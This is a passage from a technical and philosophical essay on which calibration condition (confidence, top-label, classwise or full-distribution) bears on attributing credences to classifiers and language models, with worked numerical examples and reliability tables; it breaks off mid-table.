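# Which calibration measure matters for attributing credences to classifiers and language models

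## Credences, model probabilities and what a calibration claim says

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, on about 80 percent of the days given an 80 percent chance, and so on. Meteorologists have checked their forecasts this way for decades. Machine-learning researchers do the same with classifiers and language models, which also output numbers between 0 and 1.

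Calibration matters to philosophers too. People hold beliefs more or less firmly, and philosophers call the degree of firmness a credence. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who evaluate language models commonly attribute credences to them. A good match between a model's numbers and the facts can look like a reason to do so, but how good a reason depends on exactly what has to match. Several conditions are called calibration, and a model can meet one and fail another.

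### Credences

In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) gives the example of Amy, who is 50 percent confident that her package was delivered. Having a credence of 0.5 is the same thing as being 50 percent confident, so Amy has a credence of 0.5 that it was delivered. The number describes Amy rather than the package, which by now has either arrived or not.

Credences are linked to action. In a simple version of this link, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone with credence *a* in a proposition can accept paying $100 × *a* for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true. Amy could pay $50 for a ticket on her package. This link is the basis of a classic argument that credences should be coherent, meaning that they should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30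 in its negation. They will pay $75 for one ticket and $30 for the other, $105 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay out $100, so they will lose $5 whether or not the proposition is true.

Philosophers disagree about what the number stands for. Keeling and Street set out the two traditional readings. On the mentalist reading, a credence is a real psychological state that, together with the person's desires, causes and explains their actions. Amy goes to look on the porch because she is half confident that the package is there and would like to have it. Behaviourists instead derive the number from choices. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage shows that the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. Nothing inside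 the agent has to correspond to these credences. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (2014) summarises the betting version. Suppose a ticket pays a prize if the package is on the porch. Amy's credence is the price at which she would as willingly sell the ticket as buy it, divided by the prize.

The readings diverge over an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who hates the anxiety of gambling. She may be very confident of something and still refuse a cheap bet on it. A mentalist can still attribute a high credence to her, but a theory that identifies credences with betting rates has no rate to use.

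Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models have the mentalist reading in mind. The usual evidence is a confidence report, a token probability or a tally of repeated answers, whereas a behaviourist would want consistent choices, and the usual aim is to understand how the model works. More recent studies look at choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 questions and decisions to models about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of them screening for kidney disease. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the outputs, would predict the others. For highly capable models it did, ranking the outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a related test. If a stated probability is what drives a model's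 choice, the choice should carry no further information about the outcome once the stated probability is known.

Such work draws on both readings, since it derives a number from behaviour and then uses it to predict further behaviour. Neither reading makes calibration part of the definition of a credence, so a person who is right only half the time when 80 percent confident still has credences, even though they are poorly calibrated.

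### What classifiers and language models put out

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input it returns a vector of probabilities, one per class, which sum to 1. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a picture that gets 0.78 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.10 for toad. The classes form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is correct for each input. With only two classes, one probability is enough, because the other is 1 minus the first.

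A language model instead assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Keeling and Street give the example of the question "who directed *Fight Club*". A random draw weighted by the model's probabilities might pick "David". The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, and the next draw might be "Fincher". Repeating this produces whole answers. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "David" has probability 0.9 and "Fincher" then has probability 0.95, the pair has probability 0.855. Long answers therefore get tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, an answer of fifty tokens with probability 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.000014.

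Models can also write a percentage when asked how sure they are. The glossary in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) rightly distinguishes this percentage from the probability of a token or of a full answer, since the percentage is itself generated text.

The classifier's 0.78 is a probability that the picture shows a cat, whereas the 0.9 for "David" is a probability about text, that this token comes next. "David" could be the start of a wrong answer ("David Lynch"), and a right answer could start with some other word. To get from token probabilities to a probability for a proposition about the world, researchers need a readout, a procedure for extracting that probability from the model. They use several, which can give different results. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) propose an account of credence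 that assigns strength of belief on the basis of next-token probabilities alone. They also raise the worry that beliefs are supposed to be true, while a model trained only to continue text can succeed by reproducing the falsehoods in that text. They answer that later training which rewards truthful responses can make truth a standard for the model's internal states, so that some language models qualify as having beliefs and others don't.

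### Calibration with two possible outcomes

The standard illustration is a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, treats the announcements as the forecaster's degrees of belief and compares them with what happens in the long run. In symbols, let X be the information available for a given day, h(X) the probability that the forecaster announces, and Y the outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The forecaster is calibrated if

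P(Y = 1 | h(X) = q) = q

for every value q that the forecaster uses. In words: take all the days with an announced probability of q, and the share of them with rain is q.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from programmes in the United States that weather forecasters can produce reliable (calibrated) subjective probabilities. As Dawid notes, a forecaster can also achieve calibration trivially. If it rains on a quarter of all days, a forecaster who announces 25 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. Calibration does not measure this ability to distinguish between cases, which is called discrimination.

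When forecasts are calibrated, decisions based on them turn out, on average, as expected. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, sets the loss from carrying an umbrella on a dry day at 1 and the loss from being caught in the rain without one at 3, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. Over a hundred days with a forecast of 30 percent, someone who trusts the forecast carries the umbrella because they expect to lose 70 points with it and 90 without it. If it rains on only 20 of those days, they lose 80 points with the umbrella and would have lost 60 without it. Trusting the forecast led them to make the worse choice and to underestimate the loss from it.

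A reliability diagram displays all this at once. The horizontal axis shows the forecast probability, the vertical axis how often the event happened after forecasts of that size, and the diagonal marks perfect calibration. An invented forecaster might have this record:

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Frequency | Position in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | on the diagonal |
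| 30% | 100 | 20 | 20% | below it: forecast too high |
| 80% | 50 | 45 | 90% | above it: forecast too low |

Real forecasts seldom repeat exactly the same value, so analysts usually group similar ones into bins and plot one point per bin. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, did this for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger. For one forecasting method, going from 9 to 10 to 11 bins drastically changed the diagram. They prefer a procedure that chooses the groups from the data, on the assumption that a higher forecast never goes with a lower frequency. For the European weather centre's forecasts, this procedure shows that rain followed only 12.5 percent of the forecasts between about 17 and 38 percent, so the curve lies below the diagonal there. With 86 days, some of the gap could be luck. They therefore draw a band around the diagonal to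 show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance, and they count only a departure beyond the band as a sign of miscalibration.

### A property of a model and a population

A single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated in any useful sense. Neither rain nor a dry day shows whether a 30 percent forecast of rain was right. Höltgen defines a set of predictions as calibrated if its probabilities add up to the number of events that occur, and the rain forecaster's condition applies this definition to each group of equal forecasts. A set with one prediction can be calibrated only if that prediction is 0 or 1, so any forecast that honestly expressed uncertainty would fail.

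Calibration also depends on the test cases, not only on the model. Suppose a model forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day at two weather stations, one on the coast, where it rains on half the days, and one inland, where it rains on a tenth. If the test cases come equally from both, rain follows 30 percent of the forecasts and the model is perfectly calibrated. If three quarters of the cases come from the coast, rain follows 40 percent of the forecasts and the model is miscalibrated, though it has not changed. Even in the equal mix, 30 percent is too low for every day on the coast and too high for every day inland. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that with more than two classes, too, the usual notions of calibration do not have to hold for any particular input.

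This sits awkwardly with credences. Amy's credence concerns one package. A calibration result concerns a collection of cases that somebody chose.

### From calibration to credence

The inference under examination goes like this:

1. The model's numbers match the frequencies.
2. Numbers that match the frequencies behave as degrees of belief should.
3. So the model's numbers are credences, or at least evidence of credences.

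Dawid proved that a forecaster who has coherent credences, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This holds even for test days picked by an arbitrary rule, as long as the rule uses only what is known the day before. Without such feedback, the forecaster should expect to be calibrated only under a further condition, according to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982). Both results assume that the forecaster has credences and derive what the forecaster should expect. Attributing credences to a model because it is calibrated requires the reverse inference, from a good record to the credences behind it. Keeling and Street cite researchers who warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

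The claim that the numbers match the frequencies can be hard to interpret, but its meaning is clear when there are only two outcomes. If it rains after 30 percent of the 30 percent forecasts, it stays dry after the other 70 percent, so one equation covers both outcomes. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that many calibration conditions that otherwise differ in strength are equivalent when there are two outcomes.

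They can differ once there is a third possible answer. Pavlovic describes a self-driving car that has to decide whether a picture shows a person, an animal or no creature. Suppose two models both give 0.7 to "no creature", but one gives 0.25 to a person and 0.05 to an animal, while the other gives 0.05 to a person and 0.25 to an animal. Even if "no creature" is correct in 70 percent of such cases for both models, the remaining 30 percent could divide between people and animals in different ways. An ordinary reliability diagram won't show how they divide, because with several classes it captures only part of a model's reliability, as *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) explains.

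The demand to "match the frequencies" could thus apply to the score of the top answer, to the score of each class taken separately, or to the whole vector of scores. The names do little to distinguish these conditions, and Resin and colleagues found "top-label calibration" used for two different ones. A report that a model is well calibrated may refer to any of these, so we need to ask which one the inference to credences requires.

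## Calibration of the top answer

When machine-learning researchers report that a classifier is well calibrated, they usually mean that its top answers are right as often as their scores suggest. They collect all the top answers with scores of about 0.78, such as "cat" for the picture above, and check whether about 78% are right. They ignore the probabilities for dog and toad.

### Confidence calibration

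Let X be the input and Y its true class. Write c(X) for the class to which the model gives the highest probability and h(X) for that probability, which researchers call the model's confidence. The model has confidence calibration if

P(Y = c(X) | h(X)) = h(X).

The top answer is calibrated if, among the cases where it gets a score of 0.8, it is right 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other score. Cases with the same score count together, whether the model labelled the picture a cat or a toad.

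Considering only the top answer reduces a problem with many classes to one with two outcomes, right and wrong. The calibration condition then resembles the rain forecaster's, but the event being predicted is that the top answer is right, not that it rains. The difference matters even with two classes. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on 100 days, 70 of which turn out wet, and a 20 percent chance on another 100 days, 10 of which turn out wet. Both forecasts are 10 points too high, so the forecaster is miscalibrated about rain. But if we count only top answers, the forecaster said "rain" with confidence 0.8 and was right 70 times, and said "dry" with confidence 0.8 and was right 90 times. That makes 160 right answers out of 200, or 80 percent, so the forecaster has perfect confidence calibration.

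### How it became the default

The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), was first used for binary classifiers. In *Binary Classifier Calibration*, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) sorted predictions into ten bins and compared the average predicted probability of the positive class (rain, say) in each bin with the share of cases that were positive. They used the same measure a year later in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. The forecaster above would have an ECE of 0.1, because both kinds of forecast are off by 10 percentage points.

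In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) extended the measure to classifiers with many classes by replacing the share of positive cases with the share of correct top answers. The same forecaster gets an error of 0 under this version. They called the underlying condition simply "perfect calibration" and made ECE their primary measure.

Guo and colleagues found calibration errors between 4 and 10 percent on most of their datasets. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had a calibration error of 4.85 percent. A 110-layer ResNet, a more modern design, was more accurate but far too confident, with a calibration error of 16.53 percent. They suggest this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming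 more confident.

They also found a remedy that takes little computation, temperature scaling. It divides all of a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities, and researchers choose that number using data held back from training. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's top answers don't change. The large network's calibration error fell from 16.53 to 1.26 percent.

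Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, credits this paper with starting an intense interest in calibration, with about ten new measures a year since. Lane counts 82 major measures but describes confidence calibration as the most common form. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) also calls it the most common notion in recent literature, citing 16 papers. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, still describe ECE as the most widely used metric.

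Convenience explains part of this. Resin and colleagues note that a single reliability diagram is enough to check confidence calibration, however many classes there are. Some classifiers also report a probability only for their top answer, and Lane points out that nobody can then check any other kind of calibration.

The measure has lasted better than the finding that made it popular, which was that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined that finding. According to Lane, it found that a network's design matters more than its size, and that some of the newest designs were among the best calibrated.

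### Computing the binned ECE

To compute the binned ECE, sort n answers into bins by confidence. For each bin m, let n_m be the number of answers in it, acc_m the share of them that are right and conf_m their average confidence. Then

binned ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|.

Each bin contributes the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by its share of the answers. Here is the calculation for 100 answers with three different scores:

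| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The contributions add up to 0.09, so accuracy and confidence differ by 9 percentage points on average. This average doesn't show the direction of the error. In this example the model is too confident at 0.9 and not confident enough at 0.5.

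Because the formula uses absolute values, these two errors cannot offset each other. If all 100 answers were in a single bin, the errors would offset, and the calibration error would be only 0.01, since the average confidence is 0.76 and the overall accuracy is 0.75.

Horowitz and Gal point out that errors inside a bin can still cancel. The gap is zero whenever scores that are too low for one group of cases balance scores that are too high for another, as happened with the coastal and inland weather stations.

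A low ECE also doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Horowitz and Gal's training method pulls the predictions for similar inputs together, and applying it too strongly can lower the ECE while making the classifier less accurate. They therefore choose its settings using a score that also rewards accuracy.

The binned ECE is an estimate. The quantity that it estimates, the true calibration error, is the average gap in the whole population:

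E |P(Y = c(X) | h(X)) − h(X)|.

Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* and note that the second depends on probabilities that nobody can observe. The estimate is also biased, so even the 0.09 in the table may not be close to the true value.

### Top-label calibration

Errors can cancel between groups of cases that a user cannot tell apart, such as easy and hard questions. But every user can see which answer was given and can group the cases by it.

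Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, illustrate the problem with two equally common kinds of patient, a and b. The model predicts disease 1 for every patient of kind a and disease 2 for every patient of kind b, and always assigns the predicted disease a probability of 0.6.

| Patient | Diagnosis | Confidence | Share who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
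| a | disease 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b | disease 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Suppose there are 100 patients of each of two kinds, and the model gives its diagnosis a confidence of 0.6 for every patient. The diagnosis is right for 20 patients of the first kind and all 100 of the second, which is 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. The confidence error is therefore 0, even though 0.6 is off by 0.4 from the model's accuracy on each kind of patient.

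Gupta and Ramdas propose to group the cases by the predicted label as well as by the score. A model has top-label calibration if

P(Y = c(X) | h(X), c(X)) = h(X).

For a patient diagnosed with disease 1, the condition now concerns only those patients who also heard "disease 1, with probability 0.6". The gap is 0.4 for them, because 0.2 of them have the disease, and it is 0.4 for the patients diagnosed with disease 2, all of whom have it. The top-label error is the average of these gaps:

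0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.4.

Suppose someone treats the model's 0.6 as a credence and so sells tickets for $60 that pay $100 if the diagnosis is right. If customers have to buy a ticket on every patient, the seller breaks even. But a customer who reads the diagnoses will buy only the tickets on disease 2, which always pay out, and will gain $40 on each.

### Why the confidence error is never the larger one

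Take all the cases with a given score q and divide them by predicted label. For each label l, let w_l be its share of these cases and d_l its accuracy minus q, which is positive if the model is not confident enough and negative if it is too confident. Confidence calibration concerns the pooled accuracy, so the gap at this score is

|Σ_l w_l d_l|,

while the top-label gap is

Σ_l w_l |d_l|.

The first expression is never larger than the second, because only in the first can positive and negative differences offset each other before the absolute value is taken. Averaging over all scores preserves this order. Gupta and Ramdas prove this with Jensen's inequality. A special case of that inequality is that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values.

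The differences for the two kinds of patient are −0.4 and +0.4. They average 0, but their absolute values average 0.4. If the model were instead too confident about both diseases, by 0.1 and 0.3, both averages would be 0.2.

The top-label error must be at least as large as the confidence error, so a large confidence error means that both are large. A small confidence error doesn't show that the top-label error is small, because it can come from well-calibrated scores or from errors that cancel.

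### Should the label count?

Gupta and Ramdas see "no apparent justification for not conditioning on both" the score and the predicted class, since in practice people are told both. A patient who receives a score of 0.6 also knows which disease the model named, so the frequency that matters to them is the one among people given the same score and the same diagnosis. Confidence calibration means only that 60 percent of all patients with a score of 0.6 have whatever disease the model named for them. That figure includes diagnoses of other diseases, whose success rates are of no use to this patient.

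They also give an example where the pooled figure could do harm. A model rates a tumour as 95 percent likely to be grade III, 3 percent grade II and 2 percent grade I, and the doctors recommend an invasive treatment. The doctors want to know that only 5 percent of the patients who get this recommendation don't have a grade III tumour. Confidence calibration does not guarantee this. If the model predicts grade III and grade I equally often with 95 percent confidence, it could be right about grade III only 90 percent of the time and always right about grade I. Twice as many patients as expected would then undergo the treatment needlessly.

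The argument is convincing, but it supports more than top-label calibration. In the tumour example, the model reports three probabilities. If the doctors should condition on everything the model reports, they should condition on all three, as full-distribution calibration does. Top-label calibration is a compromise between this principle and the available data. Gupta and Ramdas stop there because they consider full-distribution calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

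Even this compromise needs a lot of data, because every label needs enough cases of its own. Gupta and Ramdas recalibrate a model separately for each predicted label, sorting that label's held-out cases into bins by score and replacing each score with the share of right answers in its bin. They prove that with at least k held-out cases in every bin, the expected top-label error is at most about √(1/(2k)), whatever the data look like. The bound is 0.1 with 50 cases per bin, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 5,000 per bin. The condition also presupposes that a label means the same thing from case to case, which is true of disease names but not of the option letters on a multiple-choice test.

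Pooling the labels is still reasonable for some purposes. Suppose a company sends a classifier's less confident answers to a human and wants to know how many of the remaining answers will be wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, it doesn't matter which labels they fall on, and confidence calibration is enough to predict their number. The company could do better with a separate threshold for each label, but it would then need scores that are calibrated for each label.

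### The difference in a real classifier

The example with two kinds of patient is an extreme case with convenient numbers. To see how much the label matters in practice, Gupta and Ramdas tested ResNet-50 and three other networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Other researchers had already trained the networks on 45,000 of the pictures. Gupta and Ramdas used another 5,000 for recalibration and measured the errors on the remaining 10,000.

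In a ten-bin reliability diagram for ResNet-50, nearly 92 percent of the test pictures fell into the top bin, with a confidence of at least 0.9. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the overall accuracy was almost the same, so the point lay nearly on the diagonal. But within that bin, the network was right only about 20 percent of the time when it answered "class 1" and about 90 percent of the time when it answered "class 8". These numbers are close to those for the invented patients.

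They then computed both errors for all four networks, with every number of bins from 5 to 25. The top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error, depending on the network and the number of bins.

Some of this difference is probably due to chance. Only about 800 of the 10,000 test pictures fall outside the top bin, and dividing them among eight bins and ten labels leaves an average of about ten pictures per group. In a group that small, chance alone typically shifts the share of correct answers by more than ten percentage points, which inflates the top-label error more than the pooled error. The contrast between class 1 and class 8 may be smaller than it looks.

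The evidence from the top bin is firmer. In that bin, the pooled gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01, but the gap for pictures the network labelled as class 4 was about 0.05. That group makes up roughly 8 percent of the test set, or about 800 pictures, which is too many for chance to explain a gap of this size.

The top-label errors of the four networks on CIFAR-10 were also small in absolute terms, ranging from 0.023 to 0.029 with 15 bins, because the networks were nearly always confident and right. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the errors ranged from 0.103 to 0.127. A typical user of the CIFAR-10 networks could rely on the pooled figure with little loss, but it could mislead someone who cares about one particular class.

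Recalibration methods that treat all labels alike did little to reduce these errors. Temperature scaling lowered ResNet-50's top-label error from 0.025 to 0.022 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.118 to 0.114 on CIFAR-100. Recalibrating separately for each predicted label lowered it to 0.020 on CIFAR-10 but raised it to 0.143 on CIFAR-100. Gupta and Ramdas attribute the increase to a lack of data. The network predicted one class for only 31 of the 5,000 pictures set aside for recalibration.

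### One name for two conditions

Both conditions defined above are called "top-label calibration". Zhou and colleagues define a "top-label" calibration error that depends only on the score, so it measures confidence calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a paper on keeping a model calibrated when the inputs change, uses "top-label calibration" in the same way. The *Theoretical Description* of MAPIE, a software library for estimating uncertainty, instead follows Gupta and Ramdas and uses the term for the condition that includes the label. Resin and colleagues call that condition "class-wise confidence calibration", which is easy to confuse with classwise calibration.

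| Source | Name | Groups cases by |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | perfect calibration | score |
| Lane | confidence or top-label calibration | score |
| *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* | top-label confidence calibration | score |
| Zhou and colleagues | top-label calibration error | score |
| *Expectation Consistency Loss* | top-label calibration | score |
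| Gupta and Ramdas | top-label calibration | score and label |
| MAPIE | top-label calibration | score and label |
| Resin and colleagues | class-wise confidence calibration | score and label |

The formula defines confidence calibration if only h(X) is to the right of the vertical bar, and top-label calibration if c(X) is there too.

"ECE" is ambiguous as well. Guo and colleagues use it for the binned estimate, whereas Gupta and Ramdas use it for the true error in the population. An ECE reported without explanation is most likely a binned estimate of the confidence error. Gupta and Ramdas observe that most works use the plain term "ECE" for the error associated with confidence calibration.

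### The answers below the top one

Both conditions concern only the probability of the top answer. A model can meet them whatever probabilities it gives to the other answers, as long as none of these exceeds the top one and they all add up to 1. Resin and colleagues give an example with three classes in which the model makes the same prediction every time:

| Class | Predicted probability | Actual frequency |
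|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The model always answers "class 1" with a confidence of 0.4 and is right 40 percent of the time, so it has confidence calibration. It also has top-label calibration, because with only one predicted label, grouping by label changes nothing. But "class 2" would be a better answer, since someone who always gave it would be right half the time.

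Resin and colleagues introduce a separate condition, modal calibration, to catch this mistake. It requires that, among the cases where the model picks a given class, that class is the most frequent true class. A table of predicted against true classes is enough to check it. But a model can pass this check too and still give poor probabilities to the remaining classes.

Those probabilities can matter more than the top one. Lane mentions safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. The self-driving car's software has to brake even for a small chance of a person on the road. Suppose it assigns 0.95 to "no creature" and 0.01 to a person, but in such cases the road is clear 95 percent of the time and a person is there 4 percent of the time. The top answer's score is exactly right, but the software underestimates the chance of a person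 being there by a factor of four.

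## Calibration of every class and of the whole distribution

A check on the top answer cannot catch the car's mistake, because it leaves out the 0.01 for a person. Researchers can include such numbers by checking each class separately or by checking the whole vector of probabilities.

### Classwise calibration

Take every picture that gets a probability of 0.3 for cat, whether or not "cat" is the top answer. Thirty percent of these pictures should show a cat. If the same holds for every other probability and every other class, the model has classwise calibration. With p_k(X) for the probability that the model gives to class k, the condition is

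P(Y = k | p_k(X)) = p_k(X) for every class k.

Each class thus poses a question like the rain forecaster's: cat or no cat, dog or no dog. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, credit the condition to Zadrozny and Elkan, who proposed it in 2002. The classwise error is the average gap for each class, averaged again over all L classes:

(1/L) Σ_k E |P(Y = k | p_k(X)) − p_k(X)|.

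A model can fail this condition and still meet both conditions on the top answer. For example, a model might predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every input, while the three classes occur with frequencies 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its only answer, "class 1", is right 60 percent of the time and is the best answer available. But the model assigns 0.3 to class 2, which occurs 10 percent of the time, and 0.1 to class 3, which occurs 30 percent of the time. The classwise error is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13.

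*Evaluating model calibration in classification* gives an example of a model that is confidence-calibrated but miscalibrated for every class. The model makes two predictions equally often. When it predicts (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the classes occur with frequencies (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and when it predicts (0.4, 0.6, 0), they occur with frequencies (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The top score is always 0.6 and the top answer is right 60 percent of the time overall, yet none of the six probabilities matches the frequency of its class. For instance, the second prediction gives the third class a probability of 0, but that class occurs in 20 percent of those cases.

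Kull and colleagues found a milder version of this in a real network, a wide ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. After temperature scaling, they tested whether chance alone could explain its remaining calibration error. They drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own probabilities, which makes the network perfectly calibrated for those labels, and computed the error for each set. The confidence error was larger than with the real labels in 170 sets, or 1.7 percent, so they did not reject confidence calibration at their threshold of 1 percent, though they would have at the more common 5 percent. For the classwise error, the figure was less than 0.01 percent, so they rejected classwise calibration.

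The network's probabilities for class 2 were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for class 4 were off in the opposite direction. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number for all classes, so it cannot correct both.

### Full-distribution calibration

Now take only the pictures with the vector (0.78, 0.12, 0.10) for cat, dog and toad. Full-distribution calibration requires that 78 percent of them show a cat, 12 percent a dog and 10 percent a toad, and likewise for every other vector that the model produces. With p(X) for the whole vector, the condition is

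P(Y = k | p(X)) = p_k(X) for every class k.

Calibration of the whole distribution differs from classwise calibration only in that it conditions on the whole vector of predicted probabilities instead of one of its entries. It is also called canonical, strong or multiclass calibration.

The error is the average distance between the predicted vector and the class frequencies when the model predicts that vector. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) defines it for any measure of distance. One common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It equals the vector's largest error in the probability of any group of classes. For the model that always predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it is half of 0 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. The squared Euclidean distance is 0.08, so two published errors are comparable only if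 they use the same distance.

A model with full-distribution calibration also meets all the other conditions. The pictures with a 0.3 for cat have many different vectors, such as (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). If 30 percent of the pictures with each of these vectors show a cat, then 30 percent of all the pictures with a 0.3 for cat show one. The argument also works for the top answer, because the vector determines both the answer and its score. But Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that the number of test cases needed to check for full-distribution calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes.

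### Every class right and every vector wrong

A model can meet the classwise condition and both conditions on the top answer without being calibrated on the whole distribution. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* gives an example with six equally common predictions. The last two columns, added here, show how probable class 1 is once class 3 is ruled out.

| Prediction | Actual frequencies | Class 1 if not class 3, predicted | Class 1 if not class 3, actual |
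|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, where it occurs 20 and 0 percent of the time, or 10 percent across both rows. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 in the next two rows, where the frequencies are 20 and 40 percent, or 30 percent together, and 0.6 in the last two, where they are 70 and 50 percent, or 60 percent together. The errors for class 2 cancel in the same way, and the probability of class 3 is correct in every row. The model therefore has classwise calibration.

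The top score is always 0.6. Each class is the top answer in two rows, and averaged over those two rows, that answer is correct 60 percent of the time. So the model is top-label calibrated, and therefore confidence calibrated. But in every row it assigns 0.1 too much probability to one of the first two classes and 0.1 too little to the other, so the full-distribution error is 0.1 in total variation.

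If the classes are three diseases, this miscalibration can mislead a doctor. When a patient gets the first prediction and a laboratory test then rules out disease 3, the doctor is left with 0.1 for disease 1 and 0.3 for disease 2, and calculates a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 for disease 1. But among patients with this prediction who don't have disease 3, half have disease 1. No other row implies a figure of 0.25, so no other group of patients offsets the error. For a ticket that pays $100 if the patient has disease 1 and refunds its price if the patient has disease 3, the model's probabilities imply a fair price of $25, but the correct price is $50.

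The gap between the conditions can be far larger. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, show that the classwise and confidence errors can both be 0 while the full-distribution error, in Euclidean distance, is at least √(0.99 − 1/L). With ten classes that is 0.94, out of a possible 1.41 or so. For example, a model might output thousands of slightly different vectors that all give the classes nearly equal probabilities, while each vector is always followed by one particular class. Every vector is then badly wrong. But many vectors share any single score, and the classes that follow them can average out to exactly that score. A gap like this requires at least three classes.

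### Groups of classes

With three classes, classwise calibration also ensures that groups of classes are calibrated. "Cat or dog" is the same event as "not toad", so its probability is 1 minus the probability of a toad. If 10 percent of the pictures given a toad probability of 0.1 show a toad, the other 90 percent show a cat or a dog, as predicted. Errors can appear only in numbers that combine the probabilities in other ways, such as a conditional probability, which divides one probability by the sum of two, or an expected loss, if all three classes have different losses.

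With four classes, "cat or dog" is no longer the opposite of a single class. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the sum of two probabilities can then be far from calibrated even if each of them is calibrated. Here is an invented model with three equally common predictions for cat, dog, car and truck:

| Prediction | Actual frequencies | Cat or dog, predicted | Cat or dog, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
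| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.0, 0.0) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
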